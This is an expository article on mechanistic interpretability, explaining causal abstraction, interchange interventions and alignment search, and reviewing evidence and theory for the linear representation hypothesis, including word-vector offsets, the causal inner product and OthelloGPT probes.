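# The linear representation hypothesis and its verification before causal variables are aligned with model internals

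## Why matching an algorithm to a network needs an assumption about encoding

The linear representation hypothesis holds that an artificial neural network encodes a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement, as a direction in the space of its internal activity, or as a linear subspace spanned by a few such directions. The hypothesis is often used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. To show that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher must find the part of the network's activity that carries each variable of the algorithm. The researcher cannot start looking without assuming something about the form of the encoding, and much existing work assumes that it is linear.

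A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, usually by applying a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below. A language model does this at every position in the text. An activation vector is the list of activations at one layer and position for one input. For example, a layer of sixteen neurons gives a vector of sixteen numbers, which is a point in a sixteen-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

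A researcher can record and overwrite any of these numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we therefore know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activations account for everything it does. That account teaches a person very little, though. People can follow an algorithm with a few meaningful variables, but it is hard to say when such an algorithm truly describes the network and when it only sounds plausible.

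### Causal models and interventions

To compare a network with an algorithm, we first describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A short computer program can be described this way, and so can a neural network, with one real-valued variable for each neuron. The neurons are the low-level variables, and the algorithm's variables are the high-level ones.

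Psychologists have tested relational reasoning in children and chimpanzees with a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. For example, the answer is "yes" for two triangles followed by two squares, and "no" for two triangles followed by a square and a pentagon. An obvious algorithm for this task, called hierarchical equality, first computes a variable Left, which records whether the first two objects match, and then a variable Right, which does the same for the last two. It then checks whether Left and Right have the same value.

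A trained network that answers every question correctly does not necessarily compute Left and Right as intermediate steps. It could instead compute only Left and leave the rest to the final step, or merely carry the identity of the first object forward. All three algorithms give the same answers on every input, so we cannot tell from its behaviour alone which one the network uses.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its mechanism, and lets everything downstream run as usual. If we give the algorithm two triangles and two squares but force Left to "differ", the answer changes from "yes" to "no", because Right still has the value "match". A network that implements the algorithm should give the same answers as the algorithm under the same interventions. But to force Left to "differ" in the network, we have to know where in the network Left is.

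### What an alignment is

An alignment specifies where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. Geiger and colleagues define it as a pair (Π, π). The partition Π divides the network's variables, called low-level variables, into cells. Each of the algorithm's variables, called high-level variables, has its own cell. The cell for a high-level variable X is Π_X, and it must contain at least one low-level variable. One further cell, possibly empty, contains all the low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The family π contains one map for each high-level variable. The map π_X takes the activations in Π_X and returns a value of X. Each possible value of X must correspond to at least one pattern of activations, but some patterns may have no corresponding value.

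Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network, built by hand, in which the alignment is easy to see. It solves hierarchical equality for four inputs x₁ to x₄ that are each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four neurons with these activations:

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first two neurons are both at 0 when x₁ and x₂ are the same, and exactly one is at 1 when they differ. So these two neurons form the cell of Left, and its value map returns "match" if their activations are equal and "differ" otherwise. The third and fourth neurons form the cell of Right in the same way. A second hidden layer of four more neurons compares the two results. The algorithm has no variable for this intermediate step, so those four neurons go into the leftover cell.

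The value maps take almost no extra work in practice. Geiger and colleagues construct them by running the network and the algorithm on the same input and letting the activations in Left's cell stand for whatever value Left took on that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activations in the cell but give Left different values, because the map would have to send one pattern to two values. In that case the proposed alignment is wrong. Otherwise, the partition and the reading of the inputs determine the rest of the alignment, so finding an alignment is mostly a matter of finding the partition.

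### Constructive abstraction and interchange interventions

Anyone can write down an alignment. To test one, use it as a dictionary. The value maps translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm; call this translation τ. They also translate an intervention that sets the whole of one or more cells into an intervention on the corresponding high-level variables; call this ω. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L under the alignment if, for every low-level intervention i that ω can translate,

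τ(the state of L under i) = the state of H under ω(i).

There are two ways to get from i to a high-level state. One is to intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The equation requires both to give the same state every time.

The value maps are defined only for patterns of activation that some real input produces, so a researcher cannot test the equation with arbitrary numbers. The usual test, an interchange intervention, uses values from a second input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations in one cell, then runs it on a base input with that cell held at the recorded activations. The researcher does the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm and checks whether the algorithm's output matches the network's.

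Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the base, the first pair matches and the second differs, so the algorithm answers "no". On the source, Left has the value "differ". If that value is copied into the base run, the algorithm has two differing pairs and answers "yes". In the hand-built network above, the same intervention gives the first two neurons their source activations, (1, 0), while the other two keep their base activations, (0, 1). The later layers then receive activations that represent two differing pairs, and the network also answers "yes".

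When a network has few enough possible inputs, one can test every input and every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues do so for a larger hand-built network whose objects are triangles, squares and pentagons. There are 81 possible inputs, 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for Left and one for Right. They confirm in code that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

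Trained networks rarely meet the standard of constructive abstraction exactly, so a score is useful for measuring how closely they match an algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is a looser standard because it compares only outputs, while constructive abstraction compares every variable, and because it averages over whichever base and source inputs the researcher draws. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task.

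### The search over locations

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned these ideas into a procedure for trained networks. A researcher writes down a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, searches for an alignment between the model's variables and places in the network, and then tests each candidate alignment with interchange interventions.

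They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Replacing the algorithm's intermediate sum for the base with the one from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The corresponding test on the network runs it on the base, but replaces the activations at the suspected location with those from the source. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 6 would mean that the location doesn't affect the answer, and an output of 15 would mean that it also carries z. If the outputs match for all pairs of inputs, and the corresponding test succeeds for the location where the network stores z, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

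In a harder, real case, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of quantifiers, negations and modifiers. BERT reached 88% accuracy on the hardest test split, against 46% for a simpler network. A tree-shaped logical algorithm had generated the correct answers, and each node supplied a high-level variable, such as the relation between the grammatical objects of the two sentences. In principle, any location in BERT might hold that relation. Geiger and colleagues judged that testing every location would be intractable, so they tested only the activation vectors above the words of the phrase in question and above two special marker tokens. Each location still required a million interventions, one for every ordered pair from a sample of 1,000 examples.

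They did not expect perfect agreement, so they measured success by the size of the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted output. BERT had a location with a sizeable group for almost every variable, and the simpler network had much smaller groups. For the relation between the objects, the best location was in the fourth layer, above the adjective modifying the first sentence's object.

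These results concern one variable at a time, and each comes from swapping a whole activation vector. If a network stores two variables in the same vector, as the hand-built network does with Left and Right in its first hidden layer, swapping the whole vector transfers both. Separating them requires partitioning the vector.

### Why the partition is hard to find

There are 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 ways to assign a layer of 16 neurons to an algorithm with two high-level variables, because each neuron may belong to the first variable, the second, or neither. Only about 131,000 of these assignments leave a variable without a neuron, and each of the others needs its own batch of interchange interventions. For a layer of 768 neurons, the width of BERT, the number of assignments has 367 digits.

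Even when the size of the cells is fixed in advance, there can be too many possible choices of neurons to search them all. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that trying all of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years. For 32 neurons out of 768, the estimate is 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. The paper's brute-force search therefore tried only sliding windows, which are runs of neighbouring neurons. This restriction is little more than a convenience, because nothing in the training of such a network gives neighbouring neurons related roles.

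They ran this search on small networks, with 16 or 32 neurons in each layer, which they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. The best windows in the first layer reached an IIA of 0.60 for Left and Right together, where guessing would give about 0.5. Then they rotated the activation vectors before dividing them up, using a rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from interchange interventions. With 16 neurons, the best of three runs reached an IIA of 1.00. The assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73.

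The rotation exposed Left and Right completely, while the search over neurons found almost nothing. But the gap between 0.60 and 1.00 cannot prove that the layer has no good partition into neurons. The 0.73 result shows that the search over windows missed at least one better assignment of neurons, and there may be others among the millions that nobody tried.

### When no partition of neurons is correct

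A longer search would not help if the right partition did not exist, and it probably often does not, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they help encode several concepts at once. Geiger and colleagues describe this as one of the main lessons of connectionist research in the 1980s, which found that networks trained by gradient descent tend to develop shared, overlapping codes in their middle layers. The cells of a partition cannot overlap, so if one neuron helps encode both Left and Right, putting it in one variable's cell leaves the other variable without part of its encoding.

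Two neurons are enough to see this happen, in an example that Geiger and colleagues work out in *Causal Abstraction*. The task is Boolean AND: given X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1, output 1 only if both are 1. The algorithm keeps the first input in a variable P and the second in a variable Q, and returns P AND Q. The network has two hidden neurons, whose activations are the inputs turned through 20 degrees:

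Y₁ = 0.940 X₁ + 0.342 X₂

Y₂ = −0.342 X₁ + 0.940 X₂

The numbers 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output neuron computes the weighted sum 1.282 Y₁ + 0.598 Y₂ and outputs 1 if the sum is exactly 2. These weights undo the rotation and add the two original inputs, so the network is right on all four input combinations.

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Y₁ | Y₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
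| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.342 | 0.940 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | −0.342 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.282 | 0.598 | 2 | 1 |

The natural alignment makes Y₁ the cell of P and Y₂ the cell of Q. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). In the algorithm, P takes the value 1 from the source, Q keeps its 1 from the base, and the output is 1. In the network, Y₁ takes 0.940 from the source and Y₂ keeps its 0.940 from the base. The weighted sum of (0.940, 0.940) is 1.766, which is below the 2 required for the output neuron to give 1, so the network gives 0 and the alignment fails.

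Each variable needs at least one neuron, so the only other alignment is the reverse, with Y₂ for P and Y₁ for Q, and it fails on the same pair of inputs. This shows that no correct partition of neurons exists in this network, which we cannot say with certainty about the trained networks.

An IIA means little without knowing what a useless alignment would score. Under either alignment here, the network and the algorithm agree on 13 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 0.81. This is only slightly above the 0.75 that a network would score by always outputting 0, since the algorithm outputs 0 in 12 of the 16 cases.

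Now rotate first. Turning the activation vector back through 20 degrees gives two new coordinates:

P = 0.940 Y₁ − 0.342 Y₂

Q = 0.342 Y₁ + 0.940 Y₂

Rotating back turns the base vector (0.342, 0.940) into (0, 1) and the source vector (0.940, −0.342) into (1, 0). Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives activations the network can use, (1.282, 0.598). The weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1, which matches the algorithm. The network and algorithm also agree on every other combination, because in the new coordinates the network copies the two inputs and tests whether they add up to 2.

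The rotation leaves the network unchanged, but it changes how we describe the activations and therefore which interventions count as altering one variable at a time. Setting P to 1 now means changing both neurons' activations together along the direction (0.940, −0.342), which keeps Q fixed.

The same failure occurs when the output neuron uses a threshold instead of requiring a sum of exactly 2, as in a version Geiger and colleagues used in 2023. This network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees in the opposite direction, adds its two hidden activations without weights, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 1.8. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm outputs 1 when P is swapped. Swapping the first neuron gives activations of 0.598 and 0.940, which total 1.538, so the network outputs 0. Undoing the rotation before the swap also repairs every case here. Geiger and colleagues conclude that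 the negative result for the neurons was spurious, since it came from an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Choosing a family of coordinate changes

In the AND example, we could read the correct rotation off the weights. In a trained network we don't know the rotation, so we have to search for both a change of coordinates and a partition of the new coordinates. The change of coordinates is called an alignment map. It must be invertible so that, after a swap in the new coordinates, we can convert back to activations that the network can run on. There are infinitely many alignment maps. The rotations of a 16-dimensional space alone form a continuous family with 120 independent angles. We therefore have to decide which kinds of map to allow before we search.

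Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class C of admissible maps. A network implements an algorithm relative to C if some map in C turns the network into a model of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. Saying that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete without a choice of C.

The main choices of map correspond to three assumptions about encoding. If encoding is neuron-aligned, each variable has its own neurons, and the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged, is enough. If encoding is linear, each variable lies along a direction or within a subspace that may involve every neuron in the layer, and a rotation or other invertible linear map will give it its own axes. If encoding may be arbitrarily non-linear, a variable can lie along a curve or be mixed with others in a more complicated way, and extracting it may take an equally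 complicated map. A wider class of maps is more likely to contain one that works, but finding one is then weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm.

The linear representation hypothesis supports the middle choice. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces of activation space. Geiger and colleagues write that if it is correct, rotations should be the only changes of coordinates that mechanistic interpretability needs, but if it is not, some variables will be found only with non-linear maps.

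That conditional does not always hold, because the hypothesis could be true of every concept in a layer even if no rotation separated them all. A rotation preserves angles, so it can bring two variables onto separate axes only if their directions are perpendicular, as those of P and Q are. If the directions meet at 60 degrees, separating them exactly requires a linear map that also stretches or shears the space. When a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of the directions cannot be perpendicular, and no invertible map of any kind can give every concept its own axis.

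A rotation that works for Left and Right in a layer of 16 neurons is evidence about those two variables in that network, not about the linear representation hypothesis in general. If the search finds no rotation that works, the encoding may be nonlinear, but the network may instead be running a different algorithm or storing the variable in another layer, or the search may have missed a rotation that works.

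Geiger and colleagues do not themselves build on the hypothesis. They worry that it is too restrictive, and would prefer a theory that allows any decomposition of a network into separable parts, with experiments used to find out which decompositions are useful. They are less worried in the 2023 paper, where they grant that a rotation will give an imperfect IIA if a variable lies on a curved surface in activation space, and that an invertible non-linear map may then work better. But they note that such maps are hard to find in practice, and think they are unlikely to be needed because the connections inside a network are linear.

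## The view that concepts are encoded linearly

Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave the simplest argument for linear encoding, which is that the connections inside a network are linear. If a concept lies along a direction in one layer's activations, a neuron in the next layer can recover its value with a single weighted sum, and another neuron can use different weights to recover a different concept from the same vector. A concept that lay along a curve would usually take extra neurons to decode. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also suggest that linear representations may emerge because they are easy to extract, but leave a full explanation to future work. Linear encoding is therefore convenient, but that doesn't show that trained networks use it.

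In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks encode all their concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they encode some of them this way. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can exclude any counterexample from the "some", whereas a single counterexample refutes the strong version. The best case is for an intermediate version, that training tends to produce linear encodings for reasons we can state and test.

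### Word vectors and their offsets

The evidence began with word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that pairs of words with the same relationship have similar differences between their vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If this held exactly, adding one gender vector to the vector for any masculine word would give the vector for its feminine counterpart.

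Researchers test such regularities with analogies like "a is to b as c is to what?" They compute b − a + c from the words' vectors and pick the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.) GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly scored 75% on early analogy tests. Lee and colleagues recount that it scored below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016 that covers more kinds of relation. Constant offsets therefore fit some relations but are poor approximations for many others.

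The analogy test is also strict. The step must have the right length as well as the right direction, and the correct answer must be a closer match than every other word in the vocabulary. A relation with a perfectly consistent direction could still fail because the step from "king" to "queen" is longer than the step from "man" to "woman".

### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, drop the requirement on length. They also point out that people had been using "linear representation" to mean three things. On the subspace notion, the vector differences between words in pairs that differ only in one concept all lie along one direction. On the measurement notion, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on activation vectors, can recover the concept. On the intervention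 notion, adding a fixed vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

To relate the three, they use the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), and it has a word vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of each word is then given by the softmax function:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Take the concept male⇒female, with pairs such as "king" and "queen". Suppose the subspace notion holds, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) is a positive multiple α of a direction γ_W, and the same is true of every other pair, with its own α. The measurement notion follows in one line, because the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels in a ratio:

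log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W.

So the same direction predicts the log-odds for every pair. Park and colleagues think of this direction, γ_W, as an ideal probe. A trained probe can pick up accidental correlations. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, a probe meant to measure language might partly measure gender. γ_W avoids this because it comes from pairs that differ only in gender.

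Intervention needs a second direction, λ_W, to add to the context vector. Its dot product with γ_W must be positive, so that adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". Its dot product with the direction γ_Z must be zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W. Park and colleagues call such concepts W and Z causally separable. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

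The directions γ_W and λ_W can differ. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (1, 1). Adding γ_W to the context would raise the log-odds for Z as well as W, because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. To change W alone, we have to add a multiple of λ_W = (1, −1), whose product with γ_W is 1 and with γ_Z is 0. This direction is 45 degrees from γ_W, the direction that measures W.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why we shouldn't expect a probe to match a difference between activation vectors. If we change coordinates with an invertible matrix A, a difference v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same outputs. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object, and converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule that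 defines lengths and angles.

### The causal inner product

Training does not determine that rule. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by A⁻ᵀ, the products λ(x) · γ(y) and all the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between concept directions can change. A cosine of 0.3 between the directions for gender and language therefore has no meaning by itself.

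Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, which makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, if there are enough such concepts to span the space, this inner product maps each γ_W to the matching λ_W, or λ_W = Mγ_W in matrix form. For the two-dimensional example, one such M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It sends (1, 0) to (1, −1) and (1, 1) to (0, 1), which are the right vectors for changing each concept alone. Once we know the shared direction for a concept, we have both the probe and the vector to add.

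Finding M from its definition would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing about one concept reveals little about another that is separable from it. For example, knowing that the word is French does not help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption lets them use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors as M. This matrix is one of a family with d free parameters, and they say they have no principle for choosing it over the others.

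Using this M is equivalent to whitening the space, which means stretching it until the word vectors are uncorrelated across axes and vary equally in all directions. Whitening is a linear alignment map that isn't a rotation, and W and Z in the example need such a map to get their own axes.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta. They used 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and uncommon words. For each concept, they averaged the differences over the word pairs, leaving out one pair each time, and measured how far the omitted difference pointed along the average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did.

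They then checked the other two notions. The direction for French⇒Spanish, computed from single words, separated random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the gender direction did not. For the intervention, they used contexts such as "Long live the", where the expected next word is "king". Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the log-odds of "King" over "king". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" was the most likely next word, and at 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely.

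Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product, but later tests have weakened this evidence. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. A LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, critiques both this paper and the earlier work. It applies the 2025 paper's code to categories of random, unrelated objects and finds the same near-perpendicular directions. The directions for joy and sadness are also nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Even word vectors from an untrained model give the same result.

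This is partly because whitening makes word vectors as nearly perpendicular as it can, and partly because the space has so many dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the model in the critique. We would therefore expect concepts to be nearly perpendicular even if they meant nothing.

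The objection does not apply to the shared directions. Random vectors in high dimensions almost never point the same way, which makes it more striking that the differences within dozens of word pairs do. Whitening can't produce this effect either. If it made all word vectors exactly perpendicular, "queen" minus "king" would be perpendicular to "woman" minus "man", and the pairs would share no direction. The objection undermines only part of the intervention results, because a random direction would also have left capitalisation alone but would not have raised "queen" above "king".

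The method also has a more practical limit because it needs pairs of single words. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) object that many concepts depend on context or have no clean pairs. They instead estimate concept directions from differences between activations.

### Why training might produce linear structure

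These tests find linear structure but do not show why it arises. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive it from the training objective. In their simplified picture of language, a list of yes-or-no concepts determines the next word. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which is then fixed by the next word, "king" or "queen". The model learns one vector for each combination of concepts a context can fix and one for each possible word, and predicts the next word with the softmax formula above.

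Jiang and colleagues' first argument concerns contexts that leave a concept open. It assumes that the concept's log-odds are the same whatever the other concepts are, as they are when the concepts are independent, and that the model has learned these odds correctly. The log-odds equal the inner product of the context vector and the difference between two word vectors. Every word pair for the concept must therefore give the same product with a given context vector, which is possible only if the differences are identical within the space that these context vectors span. The argument doesn't show that they are identical outside that space. It also requires the odds to match in every context, which Jiang and colleagues admit is a strong assumption for real language.

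The second argument, which is the paper's main contribution, covers contexts that determine the concept's value. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, but softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little more by pushing the inner products of the context and word vectors further apart. For each word pair, the difference between the two word vectors must have a large positive product with contexts that mean "female" and a large negative product with contexts that mean "male". This is a classification problem, for which gradient descent is known to converge to the direction with the widest margin between the two classes. Since the two kinds of context are the same for every word pair, every pair ends up with the same direction.

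Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which the context vectors are held fixed and training continues indefinitely. They also show that when both context and word vectors are trained from a suitable starting point, the context and word directions for a concept converge on each other. In simulations with three to seven concepts, and as many dimensions as concepts, the differences for one concept had average cosines of 0.97 to 1.00 in the word space and 0.97 to 0.99 in the context space.

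Jiang and colleagues also looked for the predicted match between context and word directions in LLaMA-2. Sentences that differ in only one concept are hard to write, so they used translations instead. They took 150 random samples for each of four language pairs from a collection of books, averaged the differences between the context vectors, and compared the result with Park and colleagues' 27 word-based directions. The translation directions aligned better with the matching concepts than with unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations. They suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

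Perfect alignment is thus a limit that real networks seem not to reach, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out why. They take a network with two layers and no non-linear functions, trained on objects that are square or circular and red or blue. Their measure of linearity is the cosine α between the direction from circles to squares among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. When α is 1, one direction encodes shape whatever the colour. They assume that the last layer always adapts fully to the one below, and that the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. The equations of training then have an exact solution, and α ends up at

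α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs vary with the combination of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs the network must learn. If both are 0.5, α ends at 0.33. If either is 0, α ends at 1. Ordinary labels that give shape and colour separately have ν_y = 0, so the network ends up with a perfectly linear encoding even when the inputs vary with the combination. If the outputs also depend on the combination, the encoding stays partly nonlinear.

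In a realistic image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Their theory also predicts that α grows with depth, and that it is lower after a neuron's non-linear function than in the weighted sum before it. They report evidence for the second prediction in the language model Gemma 4 and the vision model DINOv3. Researchers looking for a variable may therefore find a cleaner direction in the weighted sums than in the activations computed from them.

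The measure α also distinguishes linear separability from a consistent direction. A layer may allow a straight boundary between squares and circles even if the direction from one to the other changes with colour. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction, reporting that most modern models pass the test of linear separability but that this does not guarantee a consistent direction.

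### OthelloGPT

The best-known success of the linear view was first reported as evidence against it. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Although the model's input never included the board, a non-linear probe could recover the state of every square from its activations, and editing the activations to match a different board changed the predicted moves accordingly. Linear probes did badly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

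Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network, which has eight layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors. They trained the probes to tell whether a square held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing, rather than whether it was black, white or empty.

| Probe | First position tested | Fifth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
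| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state for each square at each move scored 61.8%, and a linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%.

The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A direction that encodes "mine" therefore points towards black on odd moves and towards white on even ones, and these opposite signals cancel in a linear probe for black that has to work on all moves. Empty squares are unaffected. On average about half the board is occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colours at random would score about 73%, close to the black-and-white probe's accuracy. A non-linear probe can combine the direction with the turn,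 which explains why it succeeded when the linear probe failed.

To test whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues changed a square's state by adding the corresponding direction to the activations at each layer. They compared the network's top predictions in 1,000 test positions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Adding a direction to flip a disc's colour reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear method, which needed repeated gradient steps. When they erased discs instead, the average was 0.02 errors with the linear edit and 0.11 with the non-linear one.

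The linear description also helped explain where the information comes from. Attention heads copy information between positions in a language model, and some of OthelloGPT's heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Heads in the first layer pass along which squares have been played, in a direction nearly opposite to the direction for "empty" (the average cosine was −0.86). Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected linear variable that records whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting its direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

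From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so its representation of the board does not fully explain its predictions. Editing that representation still works in these late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit, so the network may use both the board and a simpler method.

Later studies support parts of the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all of them learned the board, though this is weaker evidence on whether the encoding is linear. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller versions of OthelloGPT. A one-layer model encoded the board linearly about as well as the first layer of the larger models did. However, edits showed that a four-layer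 model used its linear encoding to choose moves, while the one-layer model did not.

A linear search can fail because the algorithm being aligned with the network has the wrong variables. In OthelloGPT, an algorithm with a variable for "black" and one with a variable for "mine" predict the same legal moves, but a linear map can find only the second algorithm's variables. This also makes the linear representation hypothesis too easy to defend. A defender can always respond to a failed search by saying that someone will find a better variable later, and Lee and colleagues complain that this lets the hypothesis escape refutation. For "mine", there is separate evidence, since adding its direction changed the moves as predicted.

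Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't choose between them from the activations alone.

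### Middle layers and rare facts

The theory of linear structure and the evidence for it mostly concern different layers. Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both start from the softmax formula, which contains only the context vector at the final layer, so their proofs don't cover earlier layers. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Yet Lee and colleagues find that linear structure in experiments is clearest in the middle of the network. Probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well after them. One study of six traits, including truthfulness and sycophancy, found that probes and interventions both worked best at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model. Gurnee and Tegmark, who recovered the latitude and longitude of places from LLaMA-2 with linear probes, found that the probes' performance levelled off about halfway through the network.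 Several of the known non-linear encodings are in the last layer.

This doesn't contradict the proofs, but it means no theorem covers the middle layers, where researchers usually look for an algorithm's variables. The argument from weighted sums applies there, since every layer feeds into another set of weights. Yang and colleagues' theory also describes hidden layers, though its exact solutions are for networks without non-linear functions. Lee and colleagues list the gap as an open problem.

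Even at a fixed layer, some knowledge appears not to be linear. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as the capital of a country. For each relation, they tested whether a single matrix and a constant vector could turn the subject's activation vector (France) into the object's (Paris). This notion of linearity is broader than a single direction, because a matrix can move different subjects in different directions. At several stages of training, they compared the results with how often the subjects and objects had occurred together in the training data. Relations tended to become linear when their subjects and objects often occurred together, but not when they rarely did.

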